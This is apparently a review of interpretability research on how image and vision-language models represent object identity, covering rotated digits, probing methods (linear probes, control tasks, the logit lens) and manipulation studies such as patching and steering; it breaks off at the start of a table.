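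The 6 and 9 even make it hard to say which way up a digit belongs. Urbano and colleagues estimate a class's natural orientation by averaging the orientations of its members. If an encoder merged 6s and 9s into one class, those orientations would form two clusters half a turn apart, and their average could fall between the clusters, with the digit on its side. For such cases they use a more robust average that falls in one of the two clusters.

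Because LGI changed its answer, a top layer that discards orientation is a poor model of what Qi and Wu observed. But the layer could still encode either the digit's current label or its shape features. The label would have to depend on orientation for this pair of digits, and shape features normally would too.

### Telling an upside-down 6 from a 9

A handwritten 9 usually doesn't look the same as an upside-down 6. In *Learning Partial Equivariances from Data*, some networks failed completely on the artificial task, where the 9s were rotated 6s. The same networks got more than 99 per cent right on ordinary MNIST digits rotated by random angles, where the 9s were ones people had written. If they had been unable to tell those 9s from 6s, they would have guessed on about a fifth of the images and got about half of those wrong, for an error of roughly 10 per cent.

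Other networks give similar results. Esteves (2020), in *Learning Equivariant Representations*, reached an error of 0.89 per cent on rotated handwritten digits by combining two networks. Bao and Song (2019), in *Equivariant Neural Networks and Equivarification*, built a network that outputs both the digit and the number of quarter turns. It got both right for 96.8 per cent of test images, so it must usually have distinguished an upside-down 6 from an upright 9. *A novel set of rotationally and translationally invariant features for images* describes an older method that computes fixed features that do not change with rotation. A classifier using these features could still separate 6s from 9s to some extent, which surprised the method's developers.

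Zhao and colleagues suggest that the cue might be a straighter side, which handwritten 9s tend to have. The stem of a 9 is often nearly straight, while the long stroke of a 6 curves into the loop, and a half turn changes neither shape. When they trained their network again, now with rotated images, and gave it the two examples turned by 170 degrees, it was most confident in "9" for the turned 9 and moderately confident in "6" for the turned 6. There may be subtler cues as well. *Robustness through Data Augmentation Loss Consistency* (2021) reports that half turns reduced a network's consistency on 6s and 9s by only 2 to 3 per cent, and explains this by saying that the network relied on features that are harder for people to pick up.

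Results from house numbers support the idea that the cue is in the handwriting. Esteves notes that the 6s and 9s on houses are usually indistinguishable once rotated. His network's error on rotated house numbers fell from 7.90 to 3.96 per cent when he removed both digits from the data. On upright house numbers, removing them made almost no difference (2.82 against 2.85 per cent).

A network could therefore have called LGI's turned digit a "9" because of its shape. The imagined 9, as an average of many examples, may well have kept a fairly straight stem, and an encoder trained to recognise digits at all angles might have used that cue. LGI output "6", as Zhao and colleagues' first network did. This is some evidence against a persistent label based on such cues, with the reservation that the PFC also received V3.

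### Experiments that would separate a current label from shape features

A useful experiment has to give different results depending on whether AIT encodes the category of the current shape or only a description of it. Researchers would also have to record AIT's activity, because the spoken or written name also depends on the readout.

An upside-down 4 or 7 is not a digit, so it makes a simple first test. Zhao and colleagues found that their network trained without rotated images recognised these digits reliably only when they were near upright. One would compare the AIT representations of many upside-down 4s to tell whether AIT encodes a current label or shape features. If AIT assigns every shape to a digit category, the upside-down 4s should fall among the representations of familiar digits, perhaps scattered over several classes. If AIT encodes strokes, they should form a compact, separate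 group, because they resemble each other more than any digit. A label with an extra value for "no digit" could also produce a separate group, so this test alone would not be decisive.

Gradual changes across a class boundary are more informative. One can deform a 4 into a 9 in small, equal steps $x_1, x_2, \dots$ and measure how far the layer's representation moves at each step:

$$d_i = \lVert r(x_{i+1}) - r(x_i) \rVert .$$

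A pure label stays constant within each class and changes abruptly at the boundary, like the unit $c$ in the example above. Shape features change more evenly, like $a$. *Categorical Perception* (2020) describes this experiment for a network with three hidden layers, trained to name MNIST digits. In every hidden layer, steps near the boundary produced larger changes than steps within a class, and the effect was stronger in deeper layers. So features and categories differed only in degree in this network, and there was no single layer at which categories appeared.

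A jump at the boundary does not prove that the network represents a category. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) explains that such stretching can come from learning categories or from discontinuities in the input. When a 4 turns into a 9, for instance, the gap at the top closes, and a detector for closed loops might respond abruptly even if it encodes nothing about digit names. *Category learning in deep neural networks* (2025) therefore measures how sensitive the representation is along the path from 4 to 9, and along another from 1 to 7, before and after the network learns the classes. For LGI, the obvious test would be to rotate the 9 a few degrees at a time until it becomes a 6, and check whether AIT's activity changes abruptly at the angle where the name changes.

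In convolutional networks, the answer probably depends on the layer's depth. *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?* (2023) compares networks trained to give a digit the same name in all four quarter turns with networks trained to name each combination of digit and rotation separately. The two kinds of network differed noticeably only in their late layers. In both, the early and middle layers were much more equivariant than invariant, which means that turning a digit changed the activations in a regular way. LGI is fully connected and its encoder was trained without names, so it might not follow the same pattern.

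Researchers could test whether the PFC uses AIT for naming by giving it the V3 vector of an upright 9 with the AIT vector of an upright 6, and then the reverse. If the name matches the AIT digit both times, AIT matters more to the answer than V3 does. If it matches the V3 digit, the 2019 demonstration reveals very little about AIT. However, the PFC never received such mismatched pairs in training and might respond to them with nonsense.

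The most direct way to tell a label from shape features is to remove the direction that separates 6s from 9s and see what else disappears. If $w$ is that direction, one replaces the representation $r$ with

$$r' = r - \frac{w \cdot r}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w .$$

In the two-unit layer, $w = (1, 0)$ and the turned 9 changes from $(-1, 0.3)$ to $(0, 0.3)$. The readout can no longer identify the digit, and a decoder can no longer place the loop, because both used the same number. In a layer with a separate label, deleting $c$ would leave $a$ unchanged, so the decoder could still draw a well-formed 6 that the network could not identify. LGI's autoencoder can draw from AIT, so the test is feasible. Finding $w$ is the hard part, because $a$ and $c$ always change together for clear 6s and 9s, and a probe trained on them would find a mixture of the two. Adding doubtful digits to the training set,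 where $a$ varies and $c$ does not, would help to separate them.

Finally, researchers could ask the network what the digit was before the rotation. LGI never learned a command such as "this was", but it could learn one. If it answered "9" to that and "6" to "this is", the original identity would have survived somewhere, even though the answer "6" alone didn't show it. The identity would most likely be in the PFC's own memory, so the researchers would have to clear that memory and ask again. A correct answer would then have to come from the visual layers, perhaps from the straight stem. Bao and Song's network already outputs both a digit and its rotation from a single picture. For an upside-down 9, the correct output is the digit 9 and an angle of 180 degrees.

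## Probing studies: from which layers can class identity be read?

Qi and Jiang could often use a simple readout to recover the digit from the top layer of an encoder like LGI's. Other researchers have since read object names and properties from most parts of much larger models, but disagree about the layer at which these become readable.

### A probe on 32 units

*Visualizing and Understanding Vision System* trained an encoder for 5 million steps, solely to reconstruct pictures of digits. A logistic regression, which relies on weighted sums of the 32 activations, then identified 60 per cent of digits correctly, against 10 per cent for guessing.

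Qi and Jiang also trained linear readouts for the digit's other properties. Position was the easiest to read, size was harder and orientation was the hardest. They attribute this mainly to the training digits, which already varied in size and slant before any resizing or rotation. The layer could still distinguish 6 from 9 even if a readout can't recover tilt accurately in degrees, because it only needs to encode whether the loop is at the top or the bottom.

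The study found no unit that stood for a single digit. Nearly all 32 units were related to digit identity, with different units linked more strongly to different digits. Unit 14 had the closest link to the digit 7, but silencing it damaged some reconstructed 7s much more than others. Unit 24 had the closest link to horizontal position, but its activity also depended on the digit shown and its handwriting style. Identity in this layer is therefore a pattern across many units, and the pattern changes when the digit moves.

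Qi and Jiang write that these responses contain "untangled object identity", which even a weighted sum can extract. This fits the 2019 contrast between untangled features and identity only if Qi and Wu meant that AIT has no explicit label for each digit. If they meant that a simple readout could not recover the digit from such a layer, the 2020 result is strong evidence against that claim. It is not conclusive, because Qi and Jiang describe their network as similar to the earlier one but do not show that it is identical.

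The 60 per cent score is also modest. It fell considerably for digits near the top or bottom of the picture, although moderate changes in size or angle reduced it only slightly for digits in the centre. LGI's naming accuracy was higher, but its PFC also received input from V3 and was not limited to a weighted sum.

### What a probe measures

Alain and Bengio introduced the linear classifier probe in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). One runs many labelled pictures through a network, records the activations $r(x)$ of one layer, and trains a classifier on them while the network's own weights stay fixed. For $K$ classes, the usual linear probe gives class $k$ the probability

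$$p(k \mid x) = \frac{e^{w_k \cdot r(x) + b_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{w_j \cdot r(x) + b_j}} .$$

Training adjusts only the weights $w_k$ and constants $b_k$, so as to minimise

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid x_i),$$

where $y_i$ is the correct class of picture $x_i$. The loss is small when the probe gives the correct classes high probabilities. Researchers repeat this for each layer and compare the accuracies.

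It is tempting to read a rise in accuracy as the point where the network finds out what the object is. But a layer that receives only the picture cannot contain more information about the object's class than the picture did. If $Y$ is the class, $X$ the picture and $I$ the mutual information (how much one variable reveals about another), then

$$I(Y; r(X)) \le I(Y; X).$$

This is the data-processing inequality. The network's weights contain information about digits in general, but they are the same for every picture, so they cannot be used to tell which digit a given picture shows.

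But processing can make the information easier to read. For example, pictures with two pixels, $u$ and $v$, each either $+1$ or $-1$, can be classed as "same" if the pixels match and "different" if they don't. No weighted sum $w_1u + w_2v + b$ separates the two classes. For both "same" pictures to score above zero, we would need $w_1 + w_2 + b > 0$ and $-w_1 - w_2 + b > 0$, and adding these gives $b > 0$. By the same reasoning, both "different" pictures score below zero only if $b < 0$. A layer with a single unit that computes $uv$ separates the classes, although it contains less information than the pixels do. A linear probe would be at chance on the pixels and perfect on that layer.

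Probe accuracy measures how accessible the class is to a particular kind of readout. A fall in accuracy from one layer to the next may mean that the network has discarded information about the class, or only that it now encodes this information in a format the probe reads less well.

### Checks on a probe

A linear probe on a layer with 4,096 units can usually fit any labelling of 4,000 pictures perfectly, even a random one, because it has more weights per class than there are pictures. Researchers therefore score it on pictures that were not used in training. Ideally, these pictures also show different objects from the training pictures. If photographs of the same mug appear in both sets, the probe may learn to recognise that mug rather than mugs in general.

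Another check is to train a second probe on shuffled labels. Sheta, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *From Behavioral Performance to Internal Competence*, did this for eight vision-language models, using questions about simple rendered objects, such as the shape of "the big brown shiny thing". Each probe had one hidden layer of 512 units and was trained on 80 per cent of the examples and tested on the other 20 per cent. Probes on Qwen2-VL and MiniCPM-o were almost perfect for many of the properties. Those on LLaVA 1.5 beat the shuffled-label probes only slightly, though the difference was statistically significant in most cases.

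Shuffled labels are a rather weak control, because they contain no pattern that carries over to new pictures. Even a very powerful probe will then be near chance in the test. Hewitt and Liang proposed a stricter control for language models in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). A control task gives each distinct word a random label and keeps that label wherever the word appears, so a probe can do well by memorising words. The equivalent for pictures would be to assign each individual mug or shoe to group A or B at random and use the same group for all its photographs. The probe's selectivity is

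$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability methods, high selectivity indicates that the representation encodes the property, while low selectivity leaves it unclear why the probe succeeded. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than probes with hidden layers when both identified parts of speech about equally well.

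Selectivity can mislead too. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one kind of probe looked the least selective because it scored 74 per cent on a control task, only about 20 points below its score on the real one. Another of the paper's tests indicated the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that a control score comes from the probe alone. If a layer identifies each word clearly, random labels for words will be easy to learn from it, so a good representation can make the probe look less selective.

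Two further comparisons show what the network contributes. One can train the same probe on an untrained copy of the network, because layers with random weights still preserve much of what is in a picture. One can also train it on the raw pixels. Lee and colleagues' experiment with upright 6s and 9s showed that pixels alone can be enough for a linear classifier.

Qi and Jiang's probe is unlikely to have memorised its training examples, because with 32 units and ten digits it has only 330 parameters. But they compare its accuracy only with guessing. Without a score for raw pixels or an untrained encoder, we know that digit identity was accessible in the top layer, but not whether the lower layers had made it more accessible.

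### Object names in the visual tokens

The logit lens needs no training at all. It takes an intermediate vector $h$ and applies the model's own output matrix $W_U$, as if $h$ had come from the last layer:

$$z = W_U h .$$

The entry of $z$ with the highest score is the vocabulary item that $h$ resembles most. Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, applied this to visual tokens inside LLaVA 1.5. In 170 photographs with fairly large objects, they counted how many of the object's patches had its name as the top entry. In the best layer for each photograph (on average, layer 25.7 of 33), 23.7 per cent did. The figure for a small Qwen2-VL model was 6.5 per cent, again in a late layer.

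These percentages understate what the tokens contain. Some patches on a patterned sweater, for example, gave "diam", presumably the start of "diamond", and "cross", which correctly describe the pattern but do not count as the object's name. Neo and colleagues were surprised that the method worked at all, because LLaVA is never trained to predict a word at an image position.

They also tested whether an object's identity depends on the tokens from its own patches. They replaced some of the visual tokens with an average token, computed from 50,000 other images, before the tokens entered the language model. They then asked LLaVA to describe the picture, say whether the object was there, or answer a question such as "What is on the bed?" The table gives the percentage of correct identifications that LLaVA lost.

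| Tokens replaced | Average number | Description | Yes or no | Open question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The object's own | 12.6 | 33 | 15 | 33 |
| The object's own and adjacent ones | 33.4 | 72 | 51 | 87 |
| Tokens with unusually large activations | 3.1 | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| Tokens with most influence on the answer, by a gradient method | 40 | 49 | 36 | 50 |
| Random tokens | 40 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Earlier work had linked the tokens with unusually large activations to information about the whole image. Removing them made little difference here, so for small objects LLaVA seems to rely mostly on the object's own area and its edges. However, the replacement removes everything about those patches, including colour, outline and texture. It therefore shows where in the picture the information for naming the object is located, but it would have the same effect if the tokens held only visual features.

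In another experiment, Neo and colleagues blocked the final position, where the answer appears, from drawing on the object's tokens and their neighbours. Blocking this in the first ten layers had no effect. Blocking it in layers 15 to 24 reduced performance to 82 per cent of its normal level, and blocking it in all layers reduced it to 67 per cent. LLaVA therefore seems to move the object's identity to the final position in the middle and later layers. Because it kept two thirds of its normal performance without this direct connection, some of the information must also pass through other positions or come from the rest of the scene.

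### Readable, less readable, readable again

The logit lens cannot be applied directly to a vision encoder, whose vectors often have a different length from the language model's. Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, get around this with a matrix $J_\ell$ for each layer $\ell$. It records how a small change in that layer affects the language model's final layer, averaged over many pictures and questions. They read a vector $h$ as

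$$\text{softmax}\big(W_U\, \text{Norm}[J_\ell (h - \mu_\ell)]\big),$$

where Norm is the model's usual rescaling step and $\mu_\ell$ is the average of $h$ over ordinary photographs. Subtracting this average matters a good deal. Without it, the top words for almost every picture are uninformative ones such as "photo" and "image".

One study gave Qwen3-VL-8B 128 photographs of 32 kinds of object, with no question, and averaged the vectors over all patches. The object's name became more readable towards the end of the vision encoder and stayed at about that level through the connector. It became less readable at the start of the language model, then more readable in later layers, eventually exceeding its level in the encoder. Readings of single patches also improved with depth. In one picture of a desk, the area around a plant pot read as "cup" in layer 18 of the encoder and as "plant" in layer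 25.

So in this model one can read an object's name from the upper part of the vision encoder, before the language model has processed anything. The dip afterwards probably occurs because the lens reads the information poorly in those layers, rather than because the model loses the object and finds it again. Qwen3-VL's language model receives no new information about the picture from the vision encoder after its first three layers, so any recovery beyond them must draw on information that was already there. There is also little reason to expect a steady rise. Alain and Bengio found that classes became easier to separate with every layer, but they explained this as an indirect effect of training the last layer to separate them. A vision-language model has to produce the right word only at the answer position, and nothing requires its visual tokens to turn into words.

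### Shared directions from the first layer

In *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026) took the vector for a word such as "Jupiter" at a given layer of Gemma 3 4B and subtracted the average vector of 100 other words. Starting from a plain grey image, they adjusted the pixels until the image's representation at that layer pointed in a similar direction. If another model, GPT-5, recognised Jupiter in the result, the representations of the word and the image must have had something relevant in common at that layer.

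At layer 1, GPT-5 recognised more than half of the animals and activities and over 70 per cent of the seasons when the question named the category ("What animal is in the image?"). Without that hint, only animals were reliably recognisable. Some of the images also contained writing that described the concept, so the word was not always matched to the concept's appearance.

Recognition fell sharply in layers 15 and 20 and recovered only partly by layers 25 and 30. Failures are hard to interpret because the search for an image can miss a suitable one. InternVL 3, the other model Wybitul and colleagues tried, had no such drop.

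A test with 100 photographs of apples and 100 of oranges is more relevant to ordinary recognition than an image made to match the word "dog". In the early and late layers of Gemma, the vector for each fruit's name was closer to photographs of that fruit than to photographs of the other. In roughly layers 15 to 22, both vectors were closer to white noise than to any of the photographs.

This appears to contradict Neo and colleagues, who found object names mainly in late layers. Wybitul and colleagues note that the logit lens favours late layers because it uses the final layer's output matrix. *LatentLens* (2026) suggests another reason for the mismatch. In all six off-the-shelf models it examined, visual tokens entering the language model resembled the partly processed word vectors of its middle layers. A visual token can therefore be in a word-like format from the start and still look meaningless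 when compared with the model's final output.

### Prompts and unused evidence

The same picture can also produce different visual tokens depending on the question. In most of these models, each position can draw only on earlier ones, so a question can influence the visual tokens only if it comes before the image. Song, Lepori and Pavlick (2026), in *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models*, put the question first. They showed Qwen 2.5 VL and InternVL3 pictures of a few coloured shapes and trained linear probes to tell from an object's tokens whether the question was about that object.

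Probe accuracy was close to chance (50 per cent) in early layers and highest in middle to late layers. With an empty prompt, or one that only described the objects, accuracy stayed at chance in every layer. Asking the model to focus on shape also strengthened the direction for an object's shape, such as "heart" or "star", and asking it to focus on colour strengthened the direction for its colour. Asking about the visual features needed to name an object can therefore make them more prominent in a layer. When Song and colleagues froze an object's tokens partway through Qwen's language model, so that later layers could no longer change them, the model became less confident in the right answer.

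A model can answer wrongly even when the information it needs is readable. Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, asked LLaVA 1.6 and Qwen 2.5 VL about the colour, material or shape of objects in about 6,000 photographs. For each wrong answer, they checked whether a probe could still find the object and the correct property in the visual tokens. In each layer, their property probe applies the output matrix to the object's tokens and counts how many competing words, such as other colours, rank below the right one. A logistic regression then combines the scores from all layers.

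The probe found the evidence in 84.4 per cent of LLaVA's errors and 70.0 per cent of Qwen's. Since a probe can be wrong, Veikherman and colleagues also derived a lower bound. Let $\mu$ be the true share of errors in which the evidence is present, $q$ the share in which the probe finds nothing, and $q_-$ the share in which it finds nothing after they have added noise to the object. They assume that the probe misses evidence that is truly absent at least as often as it misses evidence weakened by noise. Then $q \ge q_-(1-\mu)$, and so

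$$\mu \ge 1 - \frac{q}{q_-} .$$

For LLaVA, $q$ is 15.6 per cent and the bound is 77.5 per cent, which implies that noise raised the probe's failures to about 69 per cent. For Qwen, the bound is 61.0 per cent.

These figures are high, but the probe had an easier task than the model. It received the object's location in the picture, and for each property it only had to rank the right word against a short list of alternatives. The model had to locate the object and produce the word by itself. Still, knowing where the probe found evidence has some practical value. When Veikherman and colleagues made the models attend more to the object's area, they corrected 25.2 per cent of the errors where the probe had found evidence and 12 per cent of the others.

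Evidence did not appear at the same layer across models and properties. In Qwen, material was easy to read in early layers, while colours and objects became readable near the end. In LLaVA, evidence for objects grew more gradually.

### Why there is no single layer

The studies disagree partly because they read the layers in different ways. A trained probe can use any direction that separates the classes. The logit lens uses only the directions that the final layer uses for words, and Huang and Wang use a matrix to try to correct for the layers in between. Wybitul and colleagues compare images with words at the same depth. The same layer can therefore score well by one method and badly by another.

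The choice of token positions matters just as much. *Responses Fall Short of Understanding* (2026), a study of questions about documents, trains four separate classifiers at every layer, one each on the image tokens, the text tokens, all tokens and the last token alone. The four can give different results for the same layer. Which object can be read at the last token also depends on the question. Huang and Wang asked about three different objects in each of 100 scenes, and the name of the requested object rose above the other two only in later layers of the language model.

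Averaging over patches can hide an object almost completely. Michalkiewicz, Baktashmotlagh and Balakrishnan (2026), in *Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models*, explain why with a short calculation. If changing an object affects $M$ of the $N$ patches, and $\overline{\Delta x}$ is the average change in those patches, the average over the whole image changes by only

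$$\Delta z \approx \frac{M}{N}\, \overline{\Delta x} .$$

If an object covers 6 of LLaVA's 576 patches, a change in those patches would move the average over all patches by about one per cent as much, while every other object in the picture also adds variation.

The experiment used a frozen SigLIP encoder and pictures of a small coloured target, either a circle or a triangle, among 10 to 50 other shapes. Each probe had to predict the target's colour and shape in the original picture and in a copy where these had changed. Probes on a single vector for the whole image were correct for both pictures at most 3.5 per cent of the time, against 2.8 per cent by chance. A probe that learned which patches to weight most heavily reached 93.5 per cent, close to the 99.3 per cent of a probe that was given the target's location. Because the encoder was the same in all three cases, testing only the whole-image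 vector would have wrongly suggested that SigLIP does not encode the target.

Huang and Wang's layer-by-layer curve is also based on averages, but dilution should be less of a problem because each of their photographs has one main object. Dilution may have been worse for Sheta and colleagues, who averaged over all the tokens in scenes with several objects. This could explain at most part of LLaVA 1.5's weak results, because other models did well with the same averaging.

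Finally, the models differ whichever probe is used. Gemma's middle layers behave unlike InternVL's, and LLaVA lacks the extra inputs that Qwen3-VL receives from lower levels of its vision encoder. We can therefore infer little about one model from a layer number in another, and even less about a small autoencoder trained without words.

### Readable but not represented?

Some philosophers think that probing studies cannot show what a layer represents. In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) argue that decodability is a poor guide to what a brain region represents. They reject what they call the "decoder's dictum", which holds that if one can decode information from neural activity, this is strong evidence that the activity represents it. Their argument is about brain imaging, but it applies equally well to artificial networks.

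A simulation in *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* decoded the binary form of numbers from their decimal features. A system that stores six as the decimal digit 6 contains no ones and zeros, but its binary form, 110, can still be decoded because decimal and binary forms correspond systematically. A probe for "six" can succeed in the same way on a layer that stores only shape features, so Qi and Jiang's result is compatible with such a layer.

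The usual reply is that the next layer also begins with weighted sums, so it could compute in one step whatever a linear probe can. This is why researchers use linear probes.

This reply has become stronger as researchers have begun deriving probes from the model itself. *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026) treats the whole language model, with a fixed prompt, as a classifier of visual tokens, then approximates it with a linear function to get a linear probe whose task depends on the prompt. A direction found this way reflects how the model responds to its visual tokens, whereas an ordinary probe only has to fit the researcher's labels.

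But the next layer may not use the information that a probe can read. Let $\delta$ be the difference between a layer's activations for a 6 and for a 9, and let the next layer multiply its input by a matrix $A$. If $A\delta = 0$, the product is the same for both digits, even though a probe that measures activations along $\delta$ can tell them apart perfectly. In the language models discussed here, each layer adds its result to its input, so such a difference can also pass through many layers before one of them uses it, or reach the end without any effect.

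Huang and Wang tested whether the model uses the concepts they had read from its activations. They showed Qwen3-VL-8B a national flag, asked for the country's capital, and replaced the part of the language model's activations associated with that country with the corresponding part for another. Replacing just five directions per country changed nearly every answer to the other country's capital. Replacing only the directions for the country's name and its variants changed fewer than half of the answers, so a concept's name captures only part of what the model uses. These results are much better evidence than readability that the activations carry a country's identity and that later steps depend on it. But the experiment edited every layer of the language model, so it doesn't show where in the network the model uses that identity.

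## Manipulation studies: in which layers does changing the representation change the named object?

To find out where a model uses an object's identity, researchers have to make smaller edits than Huang and Wang's, usually in one layer at a time and often at only some of its token positions.

### Patching, steering and ablation

Suppose a model answers "dog" when asked about a photograph $x$ of a dog. To patch its activations, one first runs it on a photograph $\tilde{x}$ of a cat, with the same question, and saves the activations. One then runs it on the dog again, but at layer $\ell$ overwrites the activations at a chosen set of positions $S$ with the saved ones:

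$$h'_\ell(x_k) = \begin{cases} h_\ell(\tilde{x}_k) & \text{if } k \in S \\ h_\ell(x_k) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The remaining layers run as usual. Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, measure the effect with a restoration score. If $P$ is the probability that the model gives to "cat", the score is

$$\frac{P(\text{patched run}) - P(\text{dog run})}{P(\text{cat run}) - P(\text{dog run})}.$$

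A score of 0 means the patch made "cat" no more likely, and a score of 1 means it made "cat" as likely as it is when the model is given the image of the cat.

A high score shows that the patched activations carried a difference between the two photographs that was enough to change the answer. That difference might be the animal's category or only the shape of its ears. A score near zero is harder to interpret, because the patched positions may contain nothing about the animal, the later layers may no longer use them, or information about the dog at other positions may outweigh them.

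For steering, one can average a layer's activations over many photographs of dogs ($\mu_{\text{dog}}$) and many of cats ($\mu_{\text{cat}}$), and add the difference to the activations for a new photograph of a dog:

$$h_\ell(x_k) \leftarrow h_\ell(x_k) + \alpha\,(\mu_{\text{cat}} - \mu_{\text{dog}}),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. If the answer changes to "cat", the later layers respond to this direction. It doesn't follow that they rely on it when the model processes an ordinary photograph.

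In ablation, one replaces activations with zeros or with an average, as Neo and colleagues did with LLaVA's object tokens:

$$h_\ell(x_k) \leftarrow 0 \quad\text{or}\quad h_\ell(x_k) \leftarrow \bar{h} \qquad \text{for } k \in S.$$

A variant called attention knockout stops one group of positions from attending to another, without editing the activations directly. If the model then fails, either it needed the information the edit removed or the edit disrupted something else. If it still succeeds, it can do without that information, though it may normally use it.

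### Turning a chicken into a pizza

In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) combined probing with steering in LLaVA-NeXT, a successor to LLaVA 1.5 with about 7 billion parameters. They used ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. They averaged each photograph's activations over all image positions in one layer of the language model, then trained a linear probe to name the class from that average. Probes throughout the language model did about as well as linear classifiers on the output of dedicated image encoders. The averaging probably did little harm here, because an ImageNet photograph usually has one main object.

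They then picked 50 random pairs of classes, computed the difference between the two class averages for each pair, and added it at every image position in a single layer. They asked the model open questions, such as what makes the thing in the picture distinctive. GPT-4o-mini rated each answer for coherence and for how far it had moved towards the target class, and its ratings agreed well with human judges' ratings.

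The changed answers often kept something of the original scene. For a photograph of a chicken standing on leaves, a moderate push towards "pizza" produced a description of a roast chicken on a bed of dried leaves or herbs. With a stronger push, the model described a sliced pizza on a wooden table. For hay bales on a farm, a push towards "pizza" produced a description of a picnic. The description of two lions changed first to two people in lion costumes and then to two people with backpacks.

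Steering worked best in early to middle layers and weakened in later ones. Rajaram and colleagues suspected that the model stops using the image positions after some layer, so they set all of them to zero in one layer at a time. Doing this in early layers ruined the descriptions, but doing it after layer 12, well before the middle of the network, hardly affected their coherence.

However, the coherence score doesn't measure whether a description is about the right object, so a fluent description of the wrong animal would also score well. The zeroing experiment therefore doesn't establish that information about the object's identity has moved out of the image positions by layer 12. The steering results are better evidence because the second score did track the object, but they may partly reflect the scale of the activations. Activations in such models tend to grow from layer to layer, so a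 change of the same size may have less effect in a late layer.

Rajaram and colleagues also examined what their class vectors consist of. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Their dictionary had about 32,000 features, and a combination of only 20 steered the model about as well as the original vector. Features with positive weights were active on photographs of the target class, and those with negative weights on photographs of the original class. A class direction in LLaVA-NeXT may therefore be a combination of features rather than a single label, though some of these features could themselves represent something close to the class.

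### Steering with vectors from words

Rajaram and colleagues tested whether vectors computed from words can change a model's answer about a picture, as they should if the model uses one direction both for a pictured dog and for the word "dog". They computed the vectors in two ways, from the output matrix's entries for the two class names and from the activations that the names produce in the language model. Neither kind worked better than random vectors.

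Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, succeeded with vectors that came from a different model altogether. For each word $t$, they computed the direction in a layer that most increases the model's tendency to output that word,

$$v_t = J_\ell^{\top} u_t ,$$

where $u_t$ is the word's row in the output matrix. The matrix $J_\ell$ is much like the one that Huang and Wang used for reading activations. Murphy and Brostow did this for a language model and for the last layer of Qwen3-VL's vision encoder. Using 1,446 words, they found the rotation $R$ that best lines up the two sets of directions. They then tested it on 12 object classes that were not among those words, by adding

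$$R\,(v_{\text{elephant}} - v_{\text{dog}})$$

to the patch vectors of a photograph of a dog, for example.

The most informative test used a picture with the same kind of object in both halves and an edit in only one half. The edit used rotated vectors from four language models, three of which were trained only on text. When asked about each half, Qwen3-VL named the new object only in the edited half in 92 per cent of tests. The figure was 100 per cent with Qwen3-VL's own vectors, 90 per cent with a real photograph of the new object in that half, and 0.05 per cent with no edit. On whole images, the rotated vectors worked 87 per cent of the time.

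The rotation probably explains much of the difference from LLaVA-NeXT, where Rajaram and colleagues added their word vectors directly. When Murphy and Brostow replaced the language model's $v_t$ with the plain output vectors $u_t$, the rotated vectors still worked in 71 to 78 per cent of tests, compared with 77 to 84 per cent for the full method. The directions for words can therefore be arranged like those for images but point different ways. The two experiments also differed in where they made their edits, with one changing the end of the vision encoder and the other changing layers of the language model.

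A small change at the end of the vision encoder, about 8 per cent as long as a typical patch vector, was enough to change which object the model reported, and where. The edit worked even though Qwen3-VL's language model also receives features from lower levels of the encoder, which presumably still represented a dog.

The implications of this are less clear for an encoder like LGI's, which was trained without names. Murphy and Brostow used linear probes to derive class directions from DINOv2 and DINOv3, encoders trained on images alone. These directions matched those of language models no better than directions from networks with random layers did. Directions from encoders trained to name ImageNet classes did match, even though those encoders had never processed text. A layer's directions may match words only if the training includes some kind of naming.

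### How the object reaches the answer

The language model has to move the object's identity from the image positions to the position where the answer appears. Salazar and colleagues compared a direct route between these positions with a route through the words of the question. They patched the image positions, the question positions or the last position of Qwen3-VL-4B, using pairs of images with different correct answers.

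For object recognition, patching the image positions changed the answer to the other object throughout the network, while patching the question positions had no effect in any layer. Even with the question positions patched in all layers together, the answer still matched the image in every test with simple shapes and in 96.7 per cent of tests with photographs. Questions about spatial relations gave the opposite result, with 98 and 91.4 per cent of answers matching the patched question positions.

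This fits poorly with the idea that image positions stop mattering before the middle of the network, though Rajaram and colleagues tested another model and asked for longer answers. The wording of the task also affects which positions matter. When the prompt listed the possible answers, recognition in Qwen3-VL-4B relied partly on the question positions too.

Many studies of text-only language models patch just the last position, since that is where the answer appears. In a vision-language model, this can make it seem that a layer contains nothing relevant. Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, used pictures of objects in unusual colours, such as a blue banana, and patched in activations from a normal picture. They patched the layer where, according to the logit lens, the visible colour overtakes the expected one. In nine models,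 patching the last position changed the answer from the visible to the expected colour in 0 to 1 per cent of cases. Patching all positions did so in 60 to 84 per cent. The image positions alone accounted for nearly all of this effect in most models, but only 70 per cent of it in Qwen2-VL. Text positions accounted for almost none.

Patching the last position layer by layer shows why that position misleads. In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*, Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) showed Qwen2-VL-7B rows of coloured squares and asked for the colour of the square on a given side of another. They patched in the representation from a run with different colours and a different direction in the question. In *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on Qwen3-VL-8B with a strip of panels, each containing a shape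 and a letter. They asked, for example, which letter was inside the star.

| Study | Patch has no effect | Patch transfers the location | Patch transfers the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
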